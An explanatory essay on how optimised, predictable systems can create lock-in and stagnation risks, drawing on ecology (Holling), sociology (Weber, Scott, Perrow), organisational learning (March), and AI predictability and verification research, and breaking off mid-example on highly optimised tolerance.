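# Lock-in and stagnation risks from optimised, predictable technological systems

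## What optimisation, lock-in and stagnation mean

The risk of lock-in is that a society, or a technology it depends on, becomes fixed in one form for a very long time, and the risk of stagnation is that it stops producing anything new. Optimisation means adjusting a system to perform as well as possible on a chosen measure, such as cost per unit or hours without a fault. Engineers, companies and governments optimise most of what they build, usually with good results. Ecologists have argued since the 1970s that steady, well-controlled systems can lose their ability to cope with change. More recently, writers on the long-term future have asked whether advanced artificial intelligence could hold values or institutions in place for millions of years. The two groups use many of the same words but do not always mean the same things by them.

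Suppose a factory makes one size of glass jar. Over twenty years the owners have matched every mould, oven and conveyor to that jar, cut the stock of spare parts to a few days' worth and trained the staff in a single routine. The jars are cheap and nearly all of them are sound. If customers start to want a different size, the line cannot make it and the factory stands idle. This is an example of brittleness, a sharp loss of performance when conditions pass the limits a system was designed for. If a better container comes along, nobody may adopt it, because every filling machine and crate in the country fits the old jar and replacing them would cost more than the new container saves. Economists call a single technology locked in when, as here, switching to a rival no longer pays. Stagnation is a long halt or near-halt in progress, and it could happen here if nobody looks for a better container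 because the jar sells and the engineers who might have designed its successor spend their time speeding up the line. For a whole society, stagnation may be technological, scientific, economic or moral.

Any of these can happen without the others. A brittle factory can close in a lively market where a rival supplies the new size within months and shoppers hardly notice. Lock-in can persist while inventors keep patenting better containers, if no bottler will buy them. An industry can also stagnate without lock-in, if no firm is trying to make a better jar even though the first to sell one would win the whole market. The three also affect one another. Inventors give up on a market that never switches, and a breakdown sometimes finally makes people switch.

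### Efficiency, stability and two kinds of resilience

Efficiency is output per unit of resource under the conditions a system was designed for, so the jar factory's excellent figures don't show how it would do with any other product. Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what a system will do. Adaptability is the capacity to change structure or behaviour when conditions leave the range the system was designed for, and it often depends on slack. Slack is capacity, stock or time that is unused in normal operation but available when conditions change, such as the spare parts that the owners cut. Exploration is searching for new options, while exploitation, which is all the stagnant jar trade does, is refining and using the ones already known.

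Stability is harder to define, and the standard treatment comes from ecology. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) defines it as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster the system returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. The paper distinguishes this from resilience, the amount of change a system can absorb while the relationships between its parts persist. For a ball in a bowl, the steepness of the sides near the bottom determines how quickly the ball settles after a nudge, while the bowl's width and the height of its rim determine how hard a push it takes to knock the ball out. In Holling's diagram, the bowl has a slice missing from one side, which represents a prey population too small to reproduce. A ball that swings high enough leaves through this gap for good. Holling proposed measuring resilience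 by the area from which the ball still returns and the height of the lowest point on the rim, but acknowledged that researchers would seldom know enough about a real system to do so.

Holling later changed his terms in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). He used "engineering resilience" to mean resistance to disturbance and speed of return to a single equilibrium, which is roughly what he had called stability in 1973. He used "ecological resilience" to mean the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it changes regime, that is, before different variables and processes start to control its behaviour. The United States Geological Survey's *Ecological resilience* (2016) keeps this distinction and ties the engineering sense to performing a specific task consistently and predictably, which is close to what most people want from a power grid or a payroll system.

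A system can be resilient without being stable, or stable without being resilient. The numbers of the spruce budworm, an insect that strips Canadian conifers, swing violently. Holling argued that these swings allow successive generations of forest to replace one another, which secures the insect's future food. The budworm forest is therefore very unstable and very resilient. Ranched grasslands in semi-arid eastern and southern Africa are stable but much less resilient. Wild herds used to graze them in intense bursts, which kept a balance between deep-rooted grasses that survive drought and more productive grasses that do not. Ranchers stock cattle at a steady, moderate level, so the productive grasses gain ground every year and the land yields more in the short term. When a drought comes that the old mixture would have absorbed, woody shrubs can suddenly take over, and changes in soil and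 water can make the shift nearly irreversible. Brittleness has then led to a kind of lock-in, because the pasture is unlikely to recover.

Holling generalised from cases of this sort, most of them in forests, fisheries and rangeland, then looked for counterexamples. Warm-blooded animals seemed to be one, since they flourish while holding their temperature within a narrow band. He collected figures on the range of internal temperature that animals can survive, which was about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded animals on land, 30 for those in water and 20 for warm-blooded ones. Tighter regulation did go with a narrower margin, but only for internal temperature, the part being regulated. A warm-blooded animal as a whole can stay active in heat and cold that would stop a lizard. Several overlapping mechanisms, none of them very efficient alone, keep its temperature steady. The effect of stability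 therefore depends on which part of a system is constant, and on whether that constancy gives the rest more or less room to vary.

Ecological resilience also differs from adaptability, and it is not always desirable. A system may survive a shock by changing, or by being so well defended that it doesn't need to change. A dictatorship that survives every revolt has high ecological resilience. Ecologists who study managed forests worry about too little resilience, while people who fear permanent bad government worry about too much. These worries are hard to reconcile, because a system that breaks at the first surprise is unlikely to last a million years. Anyone who holds both has to explain how optimisation could make a system fragile in one respect and almost indestructible in another.

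### Competing definitions of lock-in

Economists usually explain the lock-in of a single technology by path dependence, which means that later outcomes depend on early events, including small or accidental ones. This kind of lock-in can end as soon as a rival is good enough to justify switching. Writers on the long-term future use the term for something much larger and longer-lasting.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most careful definition of lock-in. Its main thesis is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make extremely durable institutions feasible, but the definition doesn't depend on this thesis. An important feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before that time and much less afterwards, with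 far fewer outcomes still having a serious chance. For example, if five constitutions are equally likely to govern the world over the next million years, and one of them has a 98% chance after a treaty, the treaty is a lock-in event. Lock-in doesn't require a ruler or anyone's intent. Human extinction would count, as would a future in which independent groups of settlers leave in different directions and can never again act together.

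The test depends on who assigns the probabilities. Present-day people know too little, and an all-knowing observer would have no uncertainty. Finnveden and colleagues therefore imagine an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one but still treats the weather, or the exact DNA of people not yet born, as random. Someone who is unsure about an institution can then say it has a 50% chance of being very stable, meaning an even chance that this observer would expect it to last. The test also allows for partial stability, as with a constitution that might withstand everything except a popular vote.

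Global value lock-in applies the same idea to the values of everyone with power. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt one from outside it. A case counts as important if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is. The definition is neutral about whether the values are good, so a permanent guarantee of basic human rights could qualify.

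They considered and rejected the philosopher Toby Ord's older definition of lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change" (Ord, *The Precipice*, 2020). This definition doesn't specify for whom change must be almost impossible. A government might hand enforcement of its constitution to machines it has built to oppose amendments. The machines would have the power to amend the constitution but would never choose to. Whether change is impossible then depends on whether the machines count among those able to make it, and there may be no good answer. The before-and-after test avoids this question because it depends only on how likely the constitution is to change.

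The authors admit that avoiding that question has a drawback. The test cannot distinguish a rash decision to freeze someone's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument. Both make change improbable, but most people would regard them very differently because of two things the test leaves out: how the decision came about and whether anyone could still reopen it. Ord's wording is vague, but it does cover whether the decision could be reopened.

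*Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay from Forethought, a research group on advanced AI, takes the complaint about impossibility further. The term "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can escape, so it leaves out the case where people in power simply keep shaping society in a certain way. The essay instead looks for effects that could easily not have occurred, that in expectation last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change the expected value of the future. Its objection applies more to Ord's wording than to the probability test, which already covers rulers who could change course but almost certainly won't.

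Some researchers who study lock-in as a category of risk use a looser definition, on which a feature is locked in if it stays stable for a long time. This is measurable, since one can check whether something has changed between two dates, within some margin of error. But the definition also covers the pyramids of Giza, so its users have to add separately that they care about harmful or oppressive cases. A more serious weakness is that past stability is only indirect evidence of future stability. An institution can be close to collapse after a thousand years, and a week-old one might already be permanent. The probability test is therefore better for judging future risks, provided one asks separately whether the change was carefully considered.

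### Stagnation and lock-in as existential risks

Stagnation can be a by-product of lock-in or a means to it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution trying to keep its values from drifting could halt technological and social progress, so that it never faced a situation its values did not cover. This would harm it later if it had given up the technology needed to leave a dying Earth. But lock-in does not require stagnation. A civilisation with permanently fixed values could keep inventing things and settling new planets for as long as its resources lasted.

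The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed permanent stagnation as one of four classes of existential risk in a classification published in 2013. An existential risk, in this literature, is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Under permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the point at which all the major technologies exist. It might collapse and never recover, level off, or repeatedly collapse and rebuild. Under flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is badly and irreparably defective. The other two classes are extinction and the later ruin of a civilisation that had reached maturity without such defects.

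Ord classifies the same outcomes by what becomes fixed: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He divides dystopias by who wants them. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives examples. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* depicts an enforced dystopia, which a few people want and impose on the rest. In an undesired dystopia, people cannot leave an arrangement that none of them wants. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a society where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks the rules. Every citizen hates the system but obeys it. A desired dystopia has the support of most of the people, or apparent people, who live in it. Bostrom's example is a rich, busy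 civilisation that has handed its work to digital minds which turn out not to be conscious, so that nobody is left whose welfare matters.

An efficient, stable system could produce several of these outcomes. Plateauing is the most direct, since it requires only that everything keeps working and nobody finds anything better. Flawed realisation and enforced dystopia require a stable system that serves bad values, and efficiency helps by reducing the resources that control takes. Alexander's society is entirely predictable, and it persists because each person acts sensibly given what the others will do. In Bostrom's example, efficiency itself may cause the damage, because competition could favour minds that compute their goals directly over minds that feel pleasure and pain, if the first kind cost less to run. A very efficient system could cause collapse only if it were brittle, and the collapse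 would be permanent only if something else stopped the survivors from rebuilding. Repeated collapse would require people to rebuild the same fragile arrangement every time. Extinction is the least direct outcome, since it would require everyone's survival to depend on the system.

The two classifications also differ most over the plateau. Bostrom's definition makes it an existential catastrophe, because humanity has stopped short of what it could have reached. Ord has no separate category for it, and a comfortable, decent society that never advances again hardly sounds like a world of little or no value. The EA Forum entry shows how much the judgement depends on one's moral theory. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, might call a permanent plateau a dystopia even if everyone lived as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, because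 nearly all the well-being that was possible would never exist.

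## Why builders favour efficient, stable and predictable systems

People build efficient systems for good reasons. Engineers want bridges that stay up, managers want deliveries that arrive on time, and governments want steady tax revenue. Few of them intend to cause a plateau or a dystopia. The best-known early statement of their reasons is about offices rather than machines.

### Weber on calculable rules

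The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) thought bureaucracy spread because it was technically superior to every other way of running a large organisation. His chapter on bureaucracy, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, describes offices with fixed areas of authority, a clear chain of command, written files, and trained, salaried officials who work full time and follow general rules. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, call this an ideal type, meaning a deliberately simplified model. Weber did not claim that any real office matched it, and he was not recommending it.

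Weber compared bureaucracy with administration by local notables, people of standing who governed part-time and often without pay. They worked more slowly and less precisely, and were less answerable to superiors. Salaried officials usually cost the treasury more, but Weber thought they were often cheaper overall, once one counts the losses that delay and imprecision cause for everyone who deals with the administration. Committees had a different problem. Their members had to compromise between conflicting interests before they could act.

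The feature that mattered most to Weber was calculable rules, which officials apply "without regard for persons". A mill owner deciding whether to build can then estimate the mill's taxes and how a court would read its contracts, whoever holds office. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* explains that modern capitalism depends on this kind of calculation inside the firm, and that predictable law and administration support it from outside. The same rules also protect people without a business, because an official who must follow them has less room to reward friends. Weber didn't think the rules served everyone equally well, because people without property often wanted judgments that considered their circumstances and reduced inequality, which formal rules do not provide.

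A system with these merits is also hard to remove. Weber counted bureaucracy "among those social structures which are the hardest to destroy". Officials depend on it for their living, and the public cannot quickly replace the officials' training and routine, so a stoppage brings chaos. A bureaucracy will also work for almost anyone in charge. An invading army can keep a conquered country's administration running by changing the people at the top. When Bismarck resigned after years of making his ministers dependent on him, he was surprised that they carried on as if little had happened. The machinery persists, but its purposes change with whoever controls it. This falls well short of value lock-in, though it would help a ruler who wanted to impose one set of values and keep it in place.

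Weber ends *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1920) with a gloomy argument. The Puritans chose to treat work as a religious calling, but their successors have to work that way whatever they believe, because the economy that grew up around machine production leaves them no alternative, perhaps "until the last ton of fossilized coal is burnt". A Puritan minister had written that concern for worldly goods should rest on a believer's shoulders like a light cloak, and Weber wrote that the cloak had become an "iron cage". That phrase comes from his translator, Talcott Parsons. Baehr (2001), in *The “Iron Cage” and the “Shell as Hard as Steel”*, prefers a "shell as hard as steel" and points out that steel, unlike iron, is made by people. The image then suggests a casing that people built and that has changed the people inside it.

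Still, Weber wrote that nobody knew who would live in this casing in the future, and that new prophets or a revival of old ideals might yet come. He also saw that predictability helps people find their way through complicated institutions and pursue their own ends, but can reduce them to cogs.

### Legibility

Weber explained why citizens and firms want officials to be predictable. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James C. Scott asked why officials want the same of citizens. He calls their aim legibility, which Carson (2011), in *Legibility & Control*, defines as arranging a population to simplify taxation, conscription and the prevention of rebellion. Premodern rulers knew very little about their subjects' wealth, landholdings or harvests. A land tax is hard to collect fairly, or at all, without some record of who holds which field.

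Local people already have informal records that suit them well. Scott's example is a road between two towns in Connecticut, Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so people in each town know from the name where the road goes. Someone who has to find places across the whole state needs a single name for the road, and the state calls it Route 77. Scott makes the general point in *The Trouble with the View from Above*, his essay in a 2010 exchange about his ideas in the online magazine Cato Unbound. He writes that official names serve a "stranger" who must identify people and places in many localities, while customary names serve knowledgeable locals.

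Officials often change the thing they are recording as well as the record. Reason's *In a State's Eye*, a review of Scott's book, describes the enclosure of common land. Villagers had held a detailed and shifting bundle of rights in the commons, which they understood but outsiders did not, especially outsiders the villagers had reason to deceive. Tax collectors were among the main drivers of compulsory enclosure, because they wanted an accurate map of who owned and owed what. Enclosure made tax collection more efficient but did not make life simpler overall, because it shifted the complexity onto other people. The political theorist Jacob T. Levy, also in Cato Unbound, stresses that such planners often succeed. They never learn everything, but they reshape and sometimes break a society until they know enough to administer it.

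Scott criticises this process, and one of his main cases is the state forester who saw only timber. His critics answer that people also suffer when the state knows too little. In the same Cato Unbound exchange, the economist Brad DeLong grants that a state able to read society may use that ability for ideological terror or may blunder, but argues that a state unable to read society is no help against roving bandits or local bosses. A villager who escapes the tax collector because nobody has mapped the fields may have trouble proving ownership when a powerful neighbour moves the fence.

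### The practical gains

Manufacturers also favour uniformity because it saves money. If a mould for the glass jars in the earlier example costs £200,000, it adds £2 to the cost of each jar in a run of 100,000, but only a penny in a run of 20 million. Interchangeable parts also save money, because a mechanic can fit a new valve without filing it to shape and the factory can buy from any supplier who meets the standard. In this case, standardisation also makes the system more adaptable, since a factory that uses standard valves can survive its valve maker's bankruptcy more easily than one that relies on a single craftsman.

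Uniformity also makes testing worthwhile. When every boiler of a given design behaves the same way, a test on one is evidence about the rest. Engineers can list the known ways boilers fail, such as a cracked weld or a stuck safety valve, check the design against each, and certify it. A buyer who knows nothing about boilers can then rely on the certificate, although the tests cover only failures that somebody has already thought of. But changing the design means paying for the tests again, so a manufacturer with a slightly better idea may leave the certified boiler alone.

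Predictability helps settle who pays when something goes wrong. A court can hold a manufacturer responsible for a risk it should have foreseen and could have avoided. If nobody could have predicted what a machine would do, the injured person will have trouble proving that any particular decision caused the harm. Insurers also need some idea of how often a product fails before they can price a policy.

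The last gain is coordination between strangers. *Promiscuous, Productive Ideas* (2010), a reply to Scott in Cato Unbound, accepts that standard names destroy useful local knowledge, but argues that they let a larger and more varied group of people coordinate their plans. This lets traders and producers specialise more. For example, somebody in another country can make lids for a factory's jars without visiting the factory.

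Game theory, the study of how people choose when outcomes depend on one another's choices, supports a broader version of this argument. Suppose two firms deal with each other repeatedly. Each earns 3 per round if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while a firm that cheats an honest partner earns 5 and the partner earns nothing. In a single round, cheating always earns more. But suppose each firm is honest until the other cheats, and then always cheats. If there is a 90% chance after each round that the same game continues, honesty earns an expected total of 30 and cheating 14. If the chance is 40%, honesty earns 5 and cheating about 5.7. Below 50%, cheating earns more and cooperation collapses, even though neither firm has become greedier.

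People who worry about rapid technological change use this reasoning when they argue about whether stasis is safer than constant novelty. They distinguish risk from uncertainty. Players can plan around dice because they know the odds, but they cope much less well when they don't know the payoffs or can't tell whether they are still playing the same game. Containerised shipping changed the world enormously, but in ways that traders understood and had time to adjust to. More houses, cheaper power and better logistics are similar changes. Advanced AI and biotechnology may change many rules at once, faster than contracts, laws and customs can adapt. If so, even people who love competition and invention have a reason to want some predictability, since nobody invests in an experiment without expecting promises to be kept.

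The argument supports stable rules much more strongly than stable technologies, because firms can replace everything they make while contract law stays the same. It also does not show that the cooperation is worth having, since the same incentives that keep two firms honest with each other would keep two members of a price-fixing cartel loyal.

### Predictable and verified AI

AI developers have trouble providing any of these gains, since a language model may answer one question well and fail at another that looks no harder. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and others, argues that the field should put predictability ahead of performance. It defines AI predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key "validity indicators" (measurable outcomes such as accuracy or safety) of present and future AI ecosystems. An ecosystem can be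 anything from one person using one program to the whole field.

In one thought experiment, six self-driving systems all score 62.5% on average. One does worse as roads get more winding, and another does worse as fog gets thicker. Others fail in patterns too complex to predict from either feature. Passengers can use the first system safely by avoiding mountain roads, but they can't tell when the systems with complex failure patterns will be unsafe, even though the average score is the same.

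The formal measure of unpredictability, Q, is the smallest average error that any predictor from a chosen family can achieve:

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)]

Here p̂ is the predictor's probability for each outcome, v is the outcome that occurs, and S is the penalty for the gap between them. The minimum covers every predictor possible with a given budget of data and computing, so the same system can be unpredictable to a user with a notebook and quite predictable to a laboratory. Some error may remain however large the budget. If a system succeeds 70% of the time purely by chance, the best possible predictor always gives success a 70% probability, and its average squared error is still 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21.

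The aim is a good balance between high validity and low Q, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Even a simple system's success can be hard to predict. Anyone can predict the output of a program that labels every photograph "cat", but predicting when it will be right means working out which photographs show cats. Developers can find a system's validity envelope, the conditions under which they predict it will work, and avoid using it outside them.

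*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports a test of this idea on four versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, converting messy data into a standard format. Researchers trained a much smaller model to predict the failures. They avoided 46% of the failures, and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers, by refusing every task with a predicted chance of success below 1%. People seem to be worse at anticipating failures. Human ratings of difficulty predict language models' errors fairly well, but users make poor use of difficulty when deciding which answers to distrust. In 2025 Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and others followed up with *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which rates each test question on 18 scales of demand and uses the ratings to predict whether a given model will answer it correctly, including on unfamiliar benchmarks.

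Predictability appeals to developers because even an unreliable system becomes useful once its failures are foreseeable. A regulator could require evidence about where a product works, and a court could ask whether any diligent method would have predicted the harm. The system's output can still be varied and interesting. A marketing speech, for example, can surprise everyone as long as somebody can predict that it won't be offensive. But predictions depend on past tests, which provide the least evidence about conditions nobody has tried. A cautious operator who refuses every unfamiliar case will keep exploiting known uses without exploring new ones.

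Supporters of formally verified AI want proof rather than the probabilities this programme relies on. Verification means showing mathematically that a system meets a written specification in every case the proof covers, as when an engineer proves that a lift's controller never opens the doors between floors. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending this to powerful AI. The scheme needs a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm. A regulator could check the resulting certificate without trusting the developer or sampling the system's behaviour.

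Zhou and his co-authors think full verification is no longer feasible for many AI systems, especially general-purpose ones, partly because nobody has a specification to verify them against. It is very hard to specify what a general assistant must never do, whereas for a lift door it is easy. Even a flawless proof holds only as far as its model of the world is accurate. If conditions change in a way the model leaves out, the system keeps its certificate but loses the protection, and its owner might not notice this brittleness.

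### Efficiency as a ruling standard

Some critics object to using efficiency as the standard. In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean all the methods that people have rationally worked out to be the most efficient, in every field from farming to propaganda. He argued that once one method is measurably the best, people no longer really choose it. Anyone who prefers another has to explain why they want to waste time or money, and people stop discussing what the work is for. He also argued that each new technique creates problems that only more technique seems able to solve.

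The American sociologist George Ritzer updated Weber's account of rationalization in *The McDonaldization of Society* (1993). *Weber and Rationalization* (Casteel, 2021) lists the primary elements of that account as reason, calculability, predictability and efficiency. Ritzer found the last three in the fast-food restaurant, added control through machines that replace human judgment, and traced the combination into schools, hospitals and many other settings. He complained that rational systems produce irrational results. For example, customers queue for fast food and clear their own tables, and staff follow a script that neither they nor the customers would have chosen.

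A defender can answer that predictable surroundings leave people more time and attention for what they care about. A traveller who knows the trains will run can plan a day around seeing friends. Uniformity in one place also often supports variety in another. For example, a small jam maker who could not afford to design glassware can sell any jam in a standard jar. Before there were impersonal officials, decisions were often made by local notables, who made exceptions mainly for people they liked.

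The defence that efficiency serves people's own ends works better against Ritzer than against Ellul. Ritzer's diners can eat elsewhere as long as other restaurants survive. Ellul argued that competition removes the alternatives, so a defender still has to show that people can choose a less efficient method when their ends call for it. Weber held that what is rational from one point of view may be irrational from another, so a system's efficiency at serving a purpose cannot settle whether it was worth optimising for that purpose.

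### Who gains and who pays

Builders may optimise too far, even by their own standards of benefit and harm, because the gains from efficiency come soon and builders can measure and keep them. Any harm from lost flexibility comes later, and much of it falls on other people.

Suppose the jar factory spends £1 million a year on spare parts and idle capacity. Without them, a shock that comes on average once in fifty years would do £100 million of damage. The owners would bear £20 million of this, and bottlers, workers and shoppers would bear the rest. The owners gain by cutting the spending because it saves them only an expected £0.4 million a year, but society is left worse off because the total expected saving is £2 million a year. A manager who expects to move on in five years has about a 90% chance of leaving before the shock arrives, with a record of lower costs.

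Liability law can shift some of this cost back to the builder, as can insurers and regulators who require reserves. These measures work best for dangers that people can identify in advance. A court can ask whether the factory's owners should have foreseen a burst boiler, but it will rarely ask whether they should have kept engineers who could design a different container, because there is no accident to investigate and nobody can say what those engineers would have made.

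## The argument that optimisation reduces adaptability

The owners of the jar factory removed its slack because they kept the savings while other people bore most of the risk. Many safety researchers think optimisation reduces adaptability even when nobody is selfish. People improve a system by removing whatever it doesn't use in normal operation, and those unused parts are often what it would need to cope with a change. Holling made a version of this argument about rangeland and forests. If the argument is right, a well-meaning owner who planned to keep the factory for fifty years could still make it brittle.

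### Slack

Queues show what slack does. Suppose a post office has one clerk, whose utilisation is the share of working time spent serving customers. If customers arrive at random and the time each one needs also varies randomly, the simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average time from joining the queue to leaving the counter:

time in system = 1 / (1 − utilisation)

A visit lasts 5 times the clerk's average service time at 80% utilisation and 20 times at 95%. If the clerk takes two minutes per customer, a visit lasts 10 minutes at 80% and 40 minutes at 95%. The busier clerk serves nearly a fifth more customers for the same wage, so a manager who looks only at cost per customer will prefer 95%.

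Then the number of customers rises by 4%. The first clerk's utilisation rises to 83.2% and a visit lasts about 6 service times, a change few people would notice. The second clerk's utilisation rises to 98.8% and a visit lasts about 83 service times, or nearly three hours. If the number of customers rose by 6%, they would arrive faster than the second clerk could serve them, and the queue would keep growing.

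These are long-run averages, so a rise that lasted one afternoon wouldn't produce a three-hour queue. The formula also depends on randomness. If customers came by appointment and each needed exactly two minutes, the clerk could be busy 95% of the time and nobody would wait. A system needs more slack when its conditions vary more, which is one reason people who want efficiency also want predictability.

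*Efficiency trades off against resiliency*, a software engineer's essay on Made of Bugs, makes the same point about servers and then extends it to design. Programmers often gain speed by building an assumption into the code. Sorbet, a tool that checks programs for errors, makes a single pass through the code and uses only nearby information to work out what kind of data each piece handles. This makes it much more efficient, but some features of rival tools would now be impossible or extremely hard to add. The essay still defends this choice. Running without spare servers makes a system likely to break, but a company can often rent more the same day. A wrong assumption built into the code is harder to change, because the company may have to rewrite the code.

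### Tight coupling and drift

The American sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) how a small fault can bring down a large system. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little spare time or stock between them. A fault in one part reaches the next before anybody can stop it. A chemical plant that pipes a hot product straight from one vessel to another is tightly coupled, whereas a university is loosely coupled because a cancelled lecture doesn't affect the laboratory next door. Manufacturers who cut the stock between two machines save money but tighten the coupling.

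Perrow thought tight coupling was most dangerous when combined with complex interactions, where parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't see. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand. A nuclear power station has both features, and Perrow concluded that its operators should expect a serious accident sooner or later, however careful they are. Extra safety devices may not help, since each is another part that can interact with the rest. Organising the staff is also hard, because tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise.

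Researchers at Berkeley later studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have both features but very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks, and a habit of letting whoever knows most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. This weakens Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable. It does less to weaken the claim that safety reduces efficiency, because a navy has to keep paying for the extra people and training.

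Rasmussen (1997) argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that a safe system can also become dangerous gradually. He described work as bounded by the point where the firm goes bankrupt, the point where staff have more work than they will accept, and the point where the work is no longer safe. Managers push away from bankruptcy and workers look for ways to save effort, and both pressures lead towards the safety boundary. Staff constantly try small changes in how they do things, which Rasmussen compared to the jostling of molecules in a gas. Under steady pressure to save time and money, these changes add up to a drift towards unsafe work.

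Backup protections make the drift hard to notice. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in a hundred, so that all three fail together one time in a million. If one crew stops maintaining the alarm and another department disconnects the automatic shut-off, the plant depends on a single valve that fails one time in a hundred, though daily operation looks the same as before. This can happen without anyone knowing how much protection has been lost, because each group sees only its own shortcut. Rasmussen traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to local cost-saving of this kind in different parts of a shipping company.

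His evidence for the drift came largely from court reports and accident investigations. These records leave out firms that came under the same pressure and stayed safe, so they can't show how often the drift ends in disaster.

Rasmussen's remedies also complicate the idea of a simple trade-off. Widening the safety margin often fails because people adapt and use up the extra room, as drivers may when they get better brakes. Safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let staff practise working near it. He thought this could improve output as well as safety, since working close to a known limit may be safer than relying on a wide margin that erodes unnoticed.

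Erik Hollnagel, another Danish safety researcher, described a similar pressure in ordinary tasks. In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), named after the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, he argued that people never have time to check everything, so they continually decide how thorough to be. A nurse on a busy ward may not reread the label on a bottle that has been right every day for a year, assuming that the pharmacy checked it. Such shortcuts nearly always work, and the ward could not function without them. Hollnagel argued that failures come from the same shortcuts as successes, so banning shortcuts would slow the ward down every day to prevent a rare mistake. The nurse's shortcut relies on conditions staying the same, so it is most dangerous just after something has changed.

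Every team or machine can handle only a certain range of demands. The American safety researcher David Woods calls the ability to stretch beyond that range when something unexpected happens "graceful extensibility", and he treats it as the opposite of brittleness. An emergency department that is filling up after a train crash can call in off-duty staff, postpone routine operations and borrow beds from other wards. This works only if the other wards have spare capacity. If every ward runs at 98% occupancy, each looks efficient on its own but none can help another. Staff also have to notice that they are running out of room and ask for help before the department is full. Woods's theory is hard to test because nobody can measure how well a hospital would cope with an event that nobody has thought of. Exercises and near misses give only a rough indication.

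### Why learning favours exploitation

These researchers mostly ask whether a system will survive a shock. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) asked whether an organisation will keep finding better ways to work. He argued that exploitation (refining existing methods) usually displaces exploration (trying new ones) because its returns are sooner and more certain. If an engineer speeds up the jar line by 1%, the factory sees the gain in that week's figures. If the same engineer spends a year on a new container, the most likely result is nothing, and any benefit may arrive years later in another department or another firm. An organisation that learns from its results will therefore learn to refine what it already does.

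The preference is also self-reinforcing. Suppose a firm earns 80 a year from a familiar method that could never earn more than 85. A new method could eventually earn 120, but would earn only 50 at first because nobody knows how to use it, so switching would cost the firm 30 in the first year. Every improvement to the old method increases that first-year loss, so the firm may get so good at the inferior method that it doesn't switch.

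March built a computer model of how this affects what an organisation knows. Reality in the model consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each of the 50 members has a right, wrong or blank belief about every fact, and the organisation has an official view, which starts blank. In each round, members adopt parts of the official view, and the official view moves towards the beliefs of members who are right more often than it is. Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops. The organisation ends up knowing more when members conform slowly, because they keep unusual beliefs long enough for the correct ones to enter the official view.

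In another version, each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in every round. Official knowledge rose at first, then fell to the level of chance, because an organisation in complete agreement cannot respond to further changes. When March also gave each member a 10% chance per round of being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs, knowledge settled at a moderate level. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but a few knew something that the organisation did not.

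The collapse is partly built into the model, because nobody in it ever observes reality. Members learn only from the official view, which changes only in response to their beliefs, whereas people in a real firm notice when customers leave. The model better supports the narrower claim that an organisation whose members learn mainly from one another needs a steady supply of people who disagree. March noted that turnover would help much less if the organisation picked newcomers who already shared its views.

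Competition can reward exploration, but only in some markets. Suppose a hundred rivals average 50 points in a contest, with a typical spread of 10 points either way. A firm that always scores 60 beats most of them but almost never comes first, because at least one rival will almost certainly score higher. March showed that when only the winner gets a prize, variability matters more as the number of rivals grows. Reliability is an advantage when the aim is to avoid coming last. A power company is closer to this second case, because its customers gain little from an unusually good day and lose a great deal from a blackout.

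### Highly optimised tolerance

*Highly optimized tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) gives a more mathematical account of the same problem, for systems that engineers or natural selection have tuned to perform well in an uncertain environment. Such systems withstand the disturbances that shaped them but are vulnerable to rare or unplanned ones. *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (Doyle and Carlson, 2000) treats design as a choice about how to divide limited resources to reduce losses.

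Suppose a town will face either a flood, with probability 0.9, or a fire, with probability 0.1. It has one unit of protection to divide, and a threat that meets r units of protection causes a loss of 1/r. The town's planners want to minimise

expected loss = 0.9/r₁ + 0.1/r₂, where r₁ + r₂ = 1

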